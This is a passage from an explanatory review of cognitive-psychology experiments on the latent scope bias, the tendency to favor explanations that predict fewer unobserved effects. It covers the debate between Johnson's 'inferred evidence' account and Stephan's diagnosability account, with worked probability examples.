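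People might also have assumed that Daryl had no bumps because nobody mentioned any. To prevent this, the instructions for Experiment 1b said that participants were examining the victim from another room, using a spell that revealed only some of the symptoms. Experiment 1c checked whether this worked by asking 30 people how likely it was that the victim had a symptom nobody had reported. People who thought an unreported symptom was absent should have rated it well below zero, the midpoint of the scale. The average rating for symptoms that only the broad spell causes was 0.03.

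That rating is also close to correct. If spells always produce their symptoms, Daryl has bumps only if someone cast Homorula on him, so the probability of bumps is the same as the probability of Homorula. People who thought there was an even chance of bumps should therefore have thought there was an even chance of Homorula, yet the people in Experiment 1b thought Delimenta was more likely. Either people did not realize that the two probabilities should match, or the average of 0.03 combines ratings from some people who expected bumps and others who did not.

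Some people in Experiment 1c may also have taken "causes" to mean "can cause." Both spells cause spots, so Daryl must have spots if the spells always work, but people rated symptoms that both spells cause at only 1.25. Someone who reads "causes" that way might think that a spell with three possible symptoms is less likely to produce any particular one. In Experiment 1d, the researchers therefore wrote "always causes" and added that wizards cast both spells equally often, between 1 and 5 percent of the time. People still chose the narrow spell for 80 percent of the puzzles. However, they had to choose one spell, so a very slight preference would have counted as much as a strong one, and Stephan later questioned how much of the bias depends on this format.

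Experiment 2 used chemicals that only a blood test can detect instead of symptoms that anyone can see. For example, the disease Vellereum always causes abnormal levels of alanine, and the disease Pythium always causes abnormal levels of both alanine and valine. A patient has abnormal alanine, but the laboratory is behind and has not sent the valine result. People again rated the narrow disease as more likely.

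They also learned how common each disease was. In one version, a doctor who sees 750 patients a year diagnoses 75 with Vellereum and 38 with Pythium, which makes the narrow disease about twice as likely. Across the experiment, the ratio of the narrow disease to the broad one ranged from 1:2 to 2:1. The ratios were symmetrical, so neither disease should have had an advantage overall.

The base rates had no reliable effect on either rating. The same three researchers (Sussman and colleagues) later wrote that the bias holds even when base rates favor the broad explanation, though the original paper makes no strong claim about how base rates affect the bias. The experiment is too small to support the later claim well, since each ratio appeared in only about 20 of the relevant problems. Participants may also not have read closely. When the blood results left the broad disease as the only possible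 answer, they rated it at about 0.8, compared with 2.17 for the broad spell in Experiment 1b. People who made so little use of decisive evidence might easily have overlooked a base rate.

### Why George shaved his head

All of these puzzles list the effects of each cause, but people seldom have such a list in real life. For Experiment 3, Khemlani and colleagues had one group invent unusual events and another group invent explanations for them. A separate group rated each explanation on a scale from 1 (it would cause "a few similar events") to 5 (it would cause "many different events"). The narrow explanations averaged 2.28 and the broad ones 3.48.

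The 37 participants then chose from two narrow and two broad explanations for each of ten events. In one event, George dyed his hair black and then shaved his head. The narrow explanations were that he didn't like his new hair color and that he discovered lice. The broad ones were that he was having a mid-life crisis and that he was going through a fraternity initiation. People chose a narrow explanation 64 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The preference was reliable for six events and went the other way for one.

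This is the weakest of the experiments because, as the researchers acknowledge, the narrow explanations may fit the events better. "George didn't like his new hair color" implies that he dyed his hair, so it only has to explain the shaving, whereas most men in a mid-life crisis do neither. A person who reasons perfectly could therefore prefer the narrow explanation. The labels were also not always accurate. In the story of a church that built a wheelchair ramp out of Legos, the raters judged one of the "narrow" explanations to be broader than one of the "broad" ones.

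### Trombone players and monsters

People show the same preference when they sort things into groups. Sussman and colleagues gave 45 people the Tokolo problem and similar problems, each about two equally large groups. In one, the trumpet players in a school band have a star on the front of their shirts, while the trombone players have the star and also a moon on the back. People learned that a band member had a star, but not whether he or she had a moon. Averaged over all the groups, people chose the narrow group, such as the trumpet players, 66.7 percent of the time. When the known features pointed to the broad group, they chose the narrow one only 10.6 percent of the time.

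The way people talk could explain some of this. A speaker who wants to tell you that someone plays the trombone would mention the moon, so one who mentions only the star may seem to be hinting at the trumpet. Sussman and colleagues therefore designed a second experiment in which 32 people learned about the groups from pictures.

The pictures showed monsters called Bogwomblers and Queezlekins, each with a head, arms, a body and legs. For some participants, all the monsters of both kinds had the same arms, and all the Queezlekins also had the same legs. (Other participants saw different combinations of body parts.) Participants studied ten monsters of each kind and learned which food each kind eats. Then they met new monsters, some standing behind a brick wall that hid their legs, and decided whether to offer them Bogwombler treats or Queezlekin snacks.

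Hidden legs should not have favored either answer. Two of the ten Bogwomblers also had Queezlekin legs, so 12 of the 20 monsters had them, and 10 of those 12 were Queezlekins. A monster with hidden legs therefore had a probability of being a Queezlekin of

12/20 × 10/12 = 1/2

Yet people offered these monsters Bogwombler treats 68.8 percent of the time, only slightly below the 75 percent when they could see that a monster did not have Queezlekin legs.

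Many people had not learned the groups well, since a quarter of the answers were wrong even when the legs were visible. But they made the opposite mistake about as often, offering Bogwombler treats to 26.6 percent of the monsters with visible Queezlekin legs. A general liking for Bogwombler treats is therefore not a good explanation of the result. It is also hard to argue that people thought of "no Queezlekin legs" as a second defining feature of Bogwomblers, because they had seen Bogwomblers with those legs.

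People do not always prefer groups with fewer features. In a 2006 study by Patalano, Chin-Parker and Ross, which Sussman and colleagues discuss, people knew that something belonged to several groups and had to predict its other features. They preferred to base their predictions on more coherent groups, which tend to have more features in common. A group that implies many features is useful for prediction once you know that something belongs to it. The bias against such groups seems to appear when membership is in doubt.

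### Children and a covered light

Johnston, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Little Bayesians or little Einsteins?*, found the bias in children aged four to eight. In one of the four experiments, which involved magical transformations of animals, children aged five to eight preferred the narrow explanation when they could not see the feature that would have shown which explanation was right. Two others used a cardboard machine with a fan and a light, much like the toy in Bonawitz and Lombrozo's chip game.

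Johnston, Johnson and colleagues' *Probabilistic Versus Heuristic Accounts of Explanation in Children* (2015), an earlier conference paper, describes the machine in detail. One color of coin turned on the fan, and another turned on both the fan and the light. The four- and five-year-olds first practiced predicting what each coin would do, sometimes with the fan or the light under a cover. If a child guessed wrong, the experimenter lifted the cover to show what had happened. The researchers replaced children who kept making mistakes, so the rest should have understood that a covered light could still be on.

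The experimenter then covered the light and showed the child a bag with five coins of each color. With eyes closed, the experimenter drew a coin and dropped it into the machine, and the fan came on. Both kinds of coin were equally likely, but 24 of 31 children (77 percent) said it was the kind that turns on only the fan.

For another 32 children, the bag held two fan-only coins and eight coins that turn on both. Only 11 children, or 34 percent, chose the fan-only coin. The researchers describe this as a reversal of the bias, but the 21 children who chose the other kind of coin are not reliably more than half. A safer conclusion is that the base rates canceled the preference for the fan-only coin. Some of the preference may have survived, because children who matched their guesses to the odds would have chosen that coin 20 percent of the time.

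The children could see only a fan turning, so they might have chosen the coin that makes only the fan turn because it matched what they saw. Johnston and colleagues reply that children who merely matched would not have changed their answers when the bag contained different coins. But children who tend to match might also stop doing so when the odds against it are strong enough, so this reply doesn't rule out matching. Johnston and colleagues also argue that matching should be more common among younger children, and they found no difference between ages.

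The children responded to base rates, which had no detectable effect on the adults in the blood-test experiment. That does not mean children reason better, because the tasks differed. The odds in the bag were 4:1, while the adults never saw odds stronger than 2:1. The children could also see the coins, but the adults had to compare printed figures.

### Predictions from the preferred explanation

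A small bias can have larger consequences when people use the explanation they prefer to predict something else. Suppose that an animal in the distance has a 70 percent chance of being a rabbit and a 30 percent chance of being a skunk. If 80 percent of rabbits hop and 2 percent of skunks do, the probability that the animal will hop is

0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.02 ≈ 0.57

Someone who treats it as certain that the animal is a rabbit would say 80 percent instead. *Belief digitization* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2020) reports eight studies in which people reasoned this way. Participants admitted that the less plausible explanation might be true but ignored it when making predictions.

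One of the studies tested the effect of latent scope, which is the set of unobserved effects an explanation predicts. Johnson's dissertation, *Cognition as Sense-Making* (2017), reports the results. In one problem, juga snails cause lakes to lose sculpin fish, while scuta snails cause lakes to lose both sculpin fish and crayfish. Crescent Lake has lost its sculpin, but nobody knows whether it has lost its crayfish. People chose the more satisfying explanation for this problem and two similar ones. All three times, 46 percent chose the narrow explanation, the one that predicted only the observed effect, compared with the 12.5 percent expected from random choices.

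Participants also learned how often lakes with each kind of snail have bacterial growth, then estimated the probability of bacterial growth in Crescent Lake. The table shows the average estimates of those who always preferred the narrow explanation.

| Bacteria if the narrow explanation is true | Bacteria if the broad explanation is true | Estimated probability of bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Occasionally | Occasionally | 53% |
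| Usually | Occasionally | 60% |
| Occasionally | Usually | 53% |

Changing "occasionally" to "usually" for the narrow explanation raised the estimates by 7 points, while the same change for the broad explanation had no detectable effect. Even someone who gave the narrow explanation a 60 percent chance should have raised their estimate by almost 5 points when the wording changed for the broad one. With only 50 people in this analysis, the study can't firmly rule out an effect of a few points. But the pattern suggests that a doctor who slightly favors the narrow explanation might predict the course of an illness as if the broad one were impossible.

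Having to choose one explanation may have encouraged people to forget the other. Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2015) tested this in *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* by asking people to estimate the probabilities of a one-cause and a two-cause explanation instead of choosing between them. The 72 people who consistently rated one cause at least as likely as two gave the one-cause explanation a 66 percent chance on average and the two-cause explanation 34 percent. Changing what the one-cause explanation predicted moved their estimates of the predicted effect's probability by 10 points. The same change to the two-cause explanation should have moved them by about 5 points, but it made no detectable difference. People did consider both explanations in a later experiment that supplied all four of the numbers in the rabbit calculation, so they seem able to combine two explanations but rarely do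 so unprompted.

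## Whether the latent scope bias is an error

A traveler who sees a spear but no net and decides that the tribesman is probably a hunter may have misjudged the odds, or may have reasoned that a net would be hard to miss. Psychologists have defended both views. Johnson, Rajeev-Kumar and Keil argued in 2016 that people guess whether an unchecked effect is present and then treat the guess as a fact. Stephan argued in 2023 that people often have good reason to think the effect is absent. In both accounts, people favor the narrow explanation because they suppose the extra effect is missing, but the accounts differ on why people suppose this.

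### Guessing about mud on a carpet

Johnson's dissertation uses a murder case to introduce the first account. Either Professor Plum or Colonel Mustard did it, and the two are equally likely at the start. Plum would have left only a dent in the candlestick, while Mustard would have left the same dent and mud on the carpet. The candlestick has a dent, but someone cleaned the floor before the detectives looked for mud.

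A person thinking about the case notices that checking the carpet for mud would settle it. Nobody can check, so the person guesses, and the easiest way to guess is from how often carpets are muddy. Few carpets are, so the person infers that this one was probably clean. A clean carpet would clear Mustard, so the person concludes that Plum is more likely to be the murderer. Johnson uses the term "inferred evidence" for a guess about an unchecked effect that is treated as if someone had observed it.

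The mistake is to think about carpets in general. The only carpets that matter are those in cases where Plum or Mustard is the murderer. In 100 such cases, Plum is guilty in 50 and leaves the carpet clean, and Mustard is guilty in 50 and leaves it muddy. If nothing else brings in mud, then

P(mud) = P(Plum) × 0 + P(Mustard) × 1 = 1/2

The carpet is muddy exactly when Mustard is guilty, so the chance of mud equals his chance of guilt, which is 50 percent, however rare mud is in other houses. Someone who puts the chance of mud at 5 percent has also lowered Mustard's chance of guilt to 5 percent, without learning anything that distinguishes the two men.

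A common effect can mislead people in the other direction. Suppose a dog muddies the carpet on nine days out of ten. The carpet is then muddy in all 50 of Mustard's cases and in 45 of Plum's, so the chance of mud is 95 percent. This high chance is no reason to suspect Mustard, because the carpet would usually be muddy anyway. The odds stay even until someone checks the carpet. Finding mud would raise the odds that Mustard is guilty only to 10:9, while finding a clean carpet would clear him.

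Johnson suggests that people think about the wrong set of carpets because the right set is hard to keep in mind. They would have to imagine many cases instead of one, keep only those in which one of the two suspects is guilty, and then combine the cases for each suspect. Asking how often carpets are muddy is much easier. Filling in missing facts is also usually a good habit. A detective who finds chemical traces of mud can reasonably conclude that the carpet was muddy and count that as evidence against Mustard, because the traces came from that carpet.

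### Making the unchecked effect rare or common

If people guess in this way, the bias should shrink or even reverse as the unchecked effect becomes more common. Johnson first tested this with 33 people who diagnosed faulty robots. One fault always activated the signal DUF, and an equally common fault always activated both DUF and a second signal, XGR. Participants were told that a robot had DUF, but that nobody knew whether it had XGR. They also read that 25, 175, 325 or 475 out of 500 robots had XGR. On a scale from −5 to 5, where negative numbers favor the narrow explanation, the average ratings were −1.95, −1.25, 0.86 and 2.80, respectively.

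These shifts are large for a number that should make no difference. But each person saw all four rates, in four different problems, and may have adjusted their answers to follow the one number that changed. Johnson therefore gave 34 other people the task and varied the rate for DUF, the signal they already knew about. Their average answers stayed between −0.50 and −1.18, so people were not just following whichever number changed.

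A second experiment, with about 290 people, gave each person only one rate. In the scenario, two equally common diseases cause abnormal levels of a substance in the blood, and one of them also causes abnormal levels of a second substance. The second test result had not come back. When 25 percent of people had the second abnormality, the average rating was −0.64. At 50 percent it was −0.13, and at 75 percent it was 0.20. Only the first rating is clearly different from zero. With about 98 people in each group, the other two are each about one standard error from zero. So the bias disappeared when 50 percent of people had the second abnormality, but it did not reliably reverse when 75 percent did.

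Participants also estimated how common the two diseases were. The story said that they were equally common, but participants gave higher estimates for the broad disease when the second abnormality was more common. Believing that the broad disease was rarer could have justified favoring the narrow one. But people's estimates did not predict which disease they favored, and the effect of the abnormality's rate barely changed when Johnson adjusted for the estimates.

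The table compares ratings from five experiments when the unchecked effect was rare and when it was common. Where an experiment used more than two rates, the table gives the lowest and highest.

| Unchecked effect | Rating when rare | Rating when common |
|---|---|---|
| A robot's second signal (in 5% or 95% of robots) | −1.95 | 2.80 |
| A second abnormality in the blood (in 25% or 75% of people) | −0.64 | 0.20 |
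| Semi-hollow antlers on a deer (in no other species or in most) | −0.56 | 0.03 |
| Features of everyday things (in 14% or 80%, by people's own estimates) | −0.63 | −0.25 |
| A terrorist group claiming a shooting (rarely or usually) | −0.37 | 0.02 |

In every row, people favored the narrow explanation when the effect was rare. When it was common, they usually had no clear preference, and they strongly preferred the broad explanation only in the robot experiment. In daily life, most of the specific effects an explanation might predict are rare, so the same habit would usually lead people to favor narrow explanations.

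In the deer experiment, a deer with white spots belongs to one of two equally common species, only one of which has semi-hollow antlers, so the chance that the deer has them is 50 percent. A separate group of participants guessed 36 percent on average when no other species had such antlers, and 63 percent when most other species did. People therefore seem to shift their guess toward the general rate without simply adopting it.

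In another experiment, people ranked four statistics by how useful they would be for a diagnosis. Only the rates of the two causes matter, and a person needs both. People ranked the rate of the unchecked effect first 32 percent of the time, more often than any other statistic, compared with 29 percent for the rate of the broad cause and 15 percent for the rate of the narrow cause. Random rankings would put each statistic first 25 percent of the time, so the preference for the irrelevant one is modest, but it is hard to explain if people were comparing the two causes.

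One weakness of the experiment with everyday things is that people may have inferred that some rare features were absent because they would have been visible, not because they were rare. In one problem, both types of clock are rectangular, and one type is also red. Participants learned that a clock was rectangular but not whether it was red. Someone who saw the clock's shape would probably have seen its color too, so a reader might decide that the clock isn't red. In the version with a common feature, the second type of clock instead requires batteries, which are usually out of sight. Several of the other rare features were also easy to see, such as yellow spots on a blue mushroom.

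### Why the traveler sees no net

Stephan makes the same point about the Tokolo. He uses the term diagnosability for how easily someone can tell whether a feature is present, and we can measure it as the chance that an observer would have noticed the feature if it were there. Suppose that this chance is 80 percent for a fishing net. Of 100 Tokolo with spears, 50 are hunters, and the traveler notices no net on any of them. The other 50 are fishermen, and the traveler notices a net on 40 of them. That leaves 60 men on whom the traveler has noticed no net, and only 10 of these are fishermen:

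P(fisherman | no net noticed) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6

The traveler should therefore think the man is five times as likely to be a hunter as a fisherman. If the chance of noticing a net is only 50 percent, the man has a one in three chance of being a fisherman. If nobody could have noticed a net, that chance returns to one half.

The calculation assumes that a traveler who looks at a hunter and notices no net still counts as not knowing whether he has one. Suppose instead that a good look settles the question either way, and that the traveler gets a good look 80 percent of the time. The traveler then knows the answer for 40 of the hunters and 40 of the fishermen. That leaves 10 hunters and 10 fishermen about whom the traveler doesn't know, so the odds are even. Either situation fits the Tokolo story. Someone who concludes that there is no net has filled in part of the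 scene, which is reasonable but not required by the story.

Stephan ran six experiments with 2,200 participants to test whether people reason like this. For some of them, he rewrote the story so that all Tokolo wear feathered headdresses and the fishermen also have a golden molar. The traveler sees the headdress but, unsurprisingly, doesn't know about the tooth. Participants answered on a scale with a midpoint labeled "50:50 (both equally likely)."

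Of the 50 people who read about nets, 37 chose the midpoint, 12 favored the hunter and one favored the fisherman. All 50 people who read about the tooth chose the midpoint. Most people seem to have understood the problem, although the labeled midpoint may have attracted some who had not thought about it. When Stephan asked for reasons, 35 people in the net group and 48 in the tooth group clearly wrote that the two possibilities were equally likely. Seven people in the net group wrote that a net would probably have been visible, and nobody made the same argument about the tooth.

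The golden molar is also a problem for the idea that people guess from general rarity. Few people anywhere have one, so anyone who guessed that way should have decided that the man had no golden tooth and was a hunter, but nobody did. Perhaps people rely on general rarity mainly when they are told about it, as they were in several of Johnson's stories. He still found a difference in his experiment with everyday things, where people weren't told about it, but several of the rare features there were easy to see.

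Stephan found a similar difference with 252 people and three new stories. In one, a traveler in the desert finds a white flower that could be either of two equally common types. One type also has thick green leaves in one version of the story and venomous liquid in its stem in the other. Averaged over the stories, people slightly favored the narrow explanation when the unknown feature was easy to see (−0.48) and had no preference when it was hard to see (0.06). But in a story about a Swiss watch, almost everyone chose the midpoint in both versions.

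### When people have to choose

Stephan also ran the Tokolo stories with only two possible answers, hunter or fisherman. Participants then chose the hunter 80 percent of the time in the story about nets and 93 percent of the time in the story about the tooth. How easy the feature was to see made no detectable difference.

A forced choice excludes the correct answer, but that alone can't explain these numbers. Suppose everyone who thinks the odds are even flips a coin when there is no midpoint. Going by the answers on the scale, 61 percent of people would then choose the hunter in the story about nets (24 percent plus half of 74 percent), and 50 percent would do so in the story about the tooth. The real figures were much higher, so people who consider the explanations equally likely seem to lean toward the narrow one when they have to pick.

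Some participants wrote that a traveler on land is more likely to meet a hunter because fishermen spend part of their time on the water, a reason that has nothing to do with seeing the net or the tooth. Stephan suggests that people look harder for reasons like this when they have to commit to an answer. About a third of the participants wrote that they would have called the two equally likely if allowed.

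Choosing the narrow explanation to break a tie is not a mistake about probability, since neither choice is better than the other. So we can't infer from the share of people who choose the hunter how many believe a hunter is more probable. The same applies to the earlier forced-choice results, including the 80 percent who chose the narrow spell in one of the Harry Potter experiments.

### Satisfying mutations and blue-footed ducks

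To see how much the wording of the question matters, Stephan told 720 people about two equally common gene mutations. One causes a harmful change in the blood, and the other causes the same change and a second one. The narrow mutation was favored by 11 percent when people were asked which was the most probable explanation of a patient's condition, 22 percent when asked which "is" the most satisfying explanation, and 28 percent when asked which "would be" the most satisfying. Some people plainly had the patient's welfare in mind, including one who wrote that "it is better to have one abnormality than two."

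If that is what people mean by satisfying, they should prefer the broad mutation when its extra effect is healthy. An earlier experiment with 308 people gave this some support. When both mutations were beneficial, 24 percent of those who judged satisfaction favored the broad one, compared with 12 percent of those who judged probability. But the test of whether the wording had opposite effects for harmful and beneficial mutations was not significant.

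In the last experiment, Stephan tried to remove every legitimate reason for the bias at once. Participants saw a photograph, taken by an automatic camera, of a duck on a lake. One mutation turns a duck's beak blue, and an equally common one turns both the beak and the feet blue. The duck had a blue beak, and its feet were under water. For half of the participants, the feet were visible and the beak was under water. The water would hide the feet whatever their color, the question was about probability, and the scale included the correct answer. Only 6 percent of participants favored the mutation with only one effect, and the average rating was −0.04, not reliably different from zero.

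Half of the 560 participants also learned that only 5 percent of the ducks had blue feet. In this group, 12 percent favored the narrow mutation, and the average was −0.275, a small but reliable bias. Twelve people, all of whom favored the narrow mutation, gave the low rate as their reason. This is the mistake Johnson describes, and Stephan accepts that it is real. But most people who knew the rate did not make the mistake, even though they had just answered a question about it to show they had read the instructions.

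The table shows the share of people who favored the narrow explanation across Stephan's experiments. The last two rows come from a supplementary study.

| Story | Answers | Condition | Favored the narrow explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokolo | Forced choice | Unseen net | 80% |
| Tokolo | Forced choice | Unseen golden molar | 93% |
| Tokolo | Scale | Unseen net | 24% |
| Tokolo | Scale | Unseen golden molar | 0% |
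| Mutations | Scale | "Is the most probable" | 11% |
| Mutations | Scale | "Is the most satisfying" | 22% |
| Mutations | Scale | "Would be the most satisfying" | 28% |
| Ducks | Scale | No rate given for the hidden feature | 6% |
| Ducks | Scale | Hidden feature occurs in 5% of ducks | 12% |
| Blood tests | Scale | No reason for the missing result | 29% |
| Blood tests | Scale | Coffee stain over the missing result | 12% |

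When people answered on a scale, only a minority favored the narrow explanation in any condition. Stephan notes that Tsukamura and colleagues had unexpectedly found the same thing in 2022, when only a subgroup of people rating a medical case on a continuous slider showed the bias. A group's average can therefore be misleading. In these experiments, an average rating slightly below zero came from a few people with a clear preference and many with none, rather than from a weak habit that everyone shared.

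Stephan's participants may have been more careful than most. He excluded people without formal educational qualifications, and in the experiments about mutations and ducks he also excluded anyone who failed a test on the instructions three times. The shares in the table could be higher among people who read less closely.

### Late results and spilled coffee

Johnson had already tested whether people take missing information as a hint. In one experiment, 290 people diagnosed patients with the same two blood diseases. For one patient, participants read that the second result had not yet come back from the laboratory. For another, they read only that the doctor didn't know the result. The average ratings were −0.18 and −0.20, so explaining why the result was missing seemed to make no difference. For a third patient, they read nothing about the second substance, and the average was −0.85. Leaving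 something out may therefore suggest its absence more strongly than saying it is unknown.

Stephan replies that a late result can also be a hint. People may wonder why only one result is back and suppose that a quick test detected the first substance but not the second, so the laboratory is running a slower test to make sure. In his own version of the story, the doctor can't read the second result because he spilled coffee on the report, which gives no hint about what the result is. In that version, 12 percent of people favored the narrow disease, compared with 29 percent when the story gave no reason for the missing result.

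Stephan's average rating with the coffee stain was −0.167, close to Johnson's −0.18 with the late result. Johnson's average was reliably below zero, while Stephan's interval included zero, running from −0.48 to 0.10. But Johnson measured the effect more precisely, so both results are compatible with the same small bias. The studies differ mainly in the comparison group, where leaving out the reason increased the bias in Stephan's study but not in Johnson's.

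Another of Johnson's experiments is harder to reconcile with Stephan's view. Johnson gave participants various reasons why a blood test result was missing. The preference for the narrow disease was weakest when the technician's handwriting was illegible (−0.33) and strongest when no test for the substance existed (−0.92) or the substance was too small to detect (−0.87). If no test exists, the lack of a result gives no information about the patient, so people who reasoned as Stephan describes should have had no preference. Johnson suggests that people find it harder to imagine an effect that nobody could ever confirm, and so think it less likely. Johnson asked for the most satisfying explanation, which could have strengthened the preference in every case but can't explain why it varied. People may also find an explanation unsatisfying if nobody can test it, without thinking it any less probable.

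### Forty-four studies

In 2024, Johnson and the three researchers who first described the bias wrote a reply to Stephan. Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues listed all 44 studies they knew of that had compared narrow and broad explanations, made up of 35 earlier studies, seven by Stephan and two new ones. Most had found a preference for the narrow explanation, and they conclude that the bias is "both replicable and robust."

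The table is good evidence that the bias usually runs in one direction. It is much weaker evidence about how large or common the bias is, because it gives each result in a few words, without effect sizes or numbers of participants. A forced choice that 80 percent of people got "wrong" therefore counts the same as a shift of a fifth of a point on a scale. A meta-analysis would combine the effect sizes and give more weight to the more precise studies.

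Four of the 44 studies did not compare a narrow explanation with a broad one, including the experiment in which people ranked figures by usefulness and the one that measured guesses about a deer's antlers. According to several other entries, the narrow preference appeared only when the unchecked effect was rare. The studies on the list are also not very independent. At least one of the reply's four authors worked on 34 of the 35 earlier studies, all except the experiment by Tsukamura and colleagues. Researchers who share materials and methods can repeat the same flaw many times, though this doesn't make the findings wrong. Stephan's seven studies are a more independent check, and most of them found a bias in the same direction, though usually a small one.

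In their reply, Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues say that people favored the narrow explanation in the duck experiment even though the experiment dealt with all of Stephan's concerns at once. According to their own table, that is true only of the people who learned that the hidden feature was rare. The experiment supports both Johnson's account of what people do with a low rate and Stephan's claim that the bias nearly disappears without one.

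The best answer to the complaint about forced choices comes from the two new studies described earlier, in which people typed their own explanations of a patient's symptoms. Participants could easily have written that two diseases were equally likely. About a third of the answers were noncommittal, but 55 percent favored the narrow disease in one study and 62 percent in the other, while fewer than one in ten favored the broad one. The researchers report that 127 of the 187 participants across both studies showed the bias, a majority, whereas Stephan found it in a minority.

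These studies don't test Stephan's main objection, however, because the stories gave no reason for the missing information. Someone who assumed that a doctor would have noticed the other symptoms could have favored the narrow disease without making a mistake. Asking for an explanation may also encourage people to name one disease, even if they would have chosen the midpoint on a scale. The forced choices show that people who think the odds are even tend to name the narrow explanation.

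Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues argue that forced choices are worth studying anyway, because people often have to commit to one explanation in real life, as when a doctor may have to choose which of two diseases to treat first. They add that a bias can matter even if it is small or affects few people. A slight preference can decide which of two options a person picks, and people who pick one explanation often treat it as certain when they make predictions. This is a good reason to care about the preference, but it doesn't show that it is an error. If the two diseases are equally likely, the doctor makes no mistake by starting with the narrow one, unless the broad one is more dangerous to leave untreated.

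The researchers also question how much weight Stephan gives to people's written reasons. Few participants said they favored the narrow explanation because the extra effect was rare. But people are often unaware of the assumptions behind their judgments, and the low rate did change the answers in the duck experiment. Similarly, some of the people who wrote that a net would have been visible may have chosen the hunter first and thought of that reason afterward.

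### When neither account fits

Preferring a narrow explanation is clearly an error if a person knows that the explanations are equally probable, has no reason to treat the lack of information as evidence about the effect, and still rates the narrow one as more probable. Few experiments meet all of these conditions. The experiments about the duck, the coffee stain and the late blood result come closest, and in all three the average bias was small or undetectable. The error is most common when people learn that the unchecked effect is rare. When a story leaves people wondering why nobody noticed the effect, part of the apparent bias is probably sound reasoning.

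Two earlier experiments fit neither account well. In one, a brick wall hid the monsters' legs, and in the other, a cover hid the light on the children's machine. Neither barrier depended on what was behind it, so not seeing the feature was no reason to think it was absent. The features weren't rare either. More than half of the monsters that people had studied had the relevant legs, and Stephan notes that children in the machine experiment had learned that the effects occurred half of the time. Yet both adults and children usually gave the narrow answer.

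Both experiments forced people to choose, so participants may have thought the explanations equally likely and picked one only because they had to. That wouldn't explain why they so often picked the same kind. One possibility, already raised about the children's machine, is that people judge an explanation by how closely its predictions match what they have seen. Sussman and colleagues tentatively suggested this for their results with monsters. Johnson points out that it can't be the full explanation, because people's answers depend on how common the hidden effect is, which doesn't affect the match.

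Stephan thinks the bias may be stronger in children and fade as they grow up. Two of the adults in the duck experiment said their first impulse was to choose the narrow mutation, but they dropped it once they remembered that the water could be hiding the other feature. If the impulse is common, the bias should be stronger when people have to answer quickly.

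## When a single cause predicts effects nobody has checked

The simplicity preference and the latent scope bias can conflict. A single cause that accounts for several observed effects often has other effects that nobody has looked for. The latent scope bias leads people to count those unchecked effects against an explanation they would otherwise prefer for its simplicity.

For example, disease A always causes effects 1, 2 and 3, disease B always causes effect 1, and disease C always causes effect 2. A patient has effects 1 and 2, but nobody knows whether the patient has effect 3, which only A can cause. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that nobody has all three diseases. Out of 1,000 people, 100 have A and 90 have both B and C, so the priors are 0.10 and 0.09.

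If nobody could have noticed effect 3, the lack of information about it isn't evidence for or against A. The odds are 10:9 in favor of A, so a doctor who counts the unchecked effect against A will favor the less likely diagnosis.

Now suppose that someone would have noticed effect 3 in 80 percent of the patients who have it. Of the 100 people with A, only 20 would still have an unnoticed effect 3. People with B and C don't have effect 3, so all 90 remain. The odds of A against B with C are

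(0.10 × 0.2) / (0.09 × 1) = 0.02 / 0.09 = 2/9

The pair is now 4.5 times as probable as A, so a doctor who prefers one cause will lean toward the less probable explanation. The two explanations are equally probable when the chance of noticing effect 3 is 10 percent, so even a small chance of noticing it can outweigh A's higher prior probability.

The students in Lombrozo's study chose as if the odds for one cause were about four times what the base rates implied. A doctor with the same preference would treat odds of 2:9 as 8:9 and be almost undecided. A latent scope bias would push the doctor back toward the pair, but psychologists have not measured that bias in a way that allows a similar calculation.

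### Varying causes and unchecked effects together

Khemlani and colleagues suggested that both preferences might come from the same liking for explanations that require fewer comparisons. People would then try to limit both causes and unobserved effects. We can't tell from this which diagnosis they would choose here, because A has fewer causes and the pair has fewer unobserved effects.

No known experiment has asked people to choose between one cause with an unchecked effect and two causes with no unchecked effects. *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?* (Shimojo, Miwa and Terai, 2020) reports the closest experiments, which varied both the number of causes and the scope of explanations. In the first, 221 students at Nagoya University each read about four patients and estimated, from 0 to 100 percent, how likely each patient was to have a particular disease or pair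 of diseases. One patient, James, had the first of a disease's two symptoms, but the doctor lacked the equipment to check for the second. The students also read that the disease, or the pair of diseases together, affected 10, 20 or 30 percent of people.

In a second experiment, 211 other students did the same task after reading what simplicity and scope mean. The text did not indicate which kind of explanation is better. The table shows roughly how much of the variation in the estimates each factor accounted for.

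| What differed in scope | Causes, first experiment | Causes, second experiment | Scope, first experiment | Scope, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many observed symptoms the explanation predicted | 0.9% | 0.8% | 20% | 30% |
| Whether the doctor had observed both predicted symptoms or only one | 0.5% | 1.7% | 55% | 7% |
| Whether the explanation also predicted an unchecked symptom | 0.3% | 3.3% | 37% | 20% |

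The last row is the best test of latent scope because the doctor has always observed one symptom, so only the unchecked symptom differs. In the row above it, the doctor has observed two symptoms in some patients and one in others, and a second symptom is evidence for a disease. The unchecked symptom in the last row had a large effect on the estimates, even though missing equipment is not evidence about whether the patient has that symptom.

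The number of causes had no significant effect in the first experiment. In the second, it had a small but significant effect in the two versions with unchecked symptoms. Shimojo and colleagues also report an effect in the remaining version, but it fell short of the usual threshold for significance.

They found no sign that an unchecked symptom mattered more for one disease than for two. This is weak evidence that the preferences are independent, because they chose sample sizes to detect large effects and could have missed a small difference.

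The experiments were also unlikely to show a preference for fewer causes, because the students knew how common each pair of diseases was. In Lombrozo's fourth experiment, similar information greatly reduced the preference for one disease. So an unchecked effect seems to matter more than an extra cause when people know how common the combination of causes is, which they usually don't. The students also judged the explanations for different patients, so they never had to weigh an extra cause against an unchecked effect in a single diagnosis.

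### Secret groups and hidden evidence

Conspiracy theories may seem to be everyday examples of this conflict, because they can attribute many events to one secret group whose actions nobody has observed. But a theory that someone manufactured the Zika virus to harm a certain population explains only one outbreak, whereas a scientific account of how viruses spread covers many. In *Go Big or Go Hoax*, presented at the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference, Marsh and Kleinberg studied whether people see conspiracy theories as broad or narrow.

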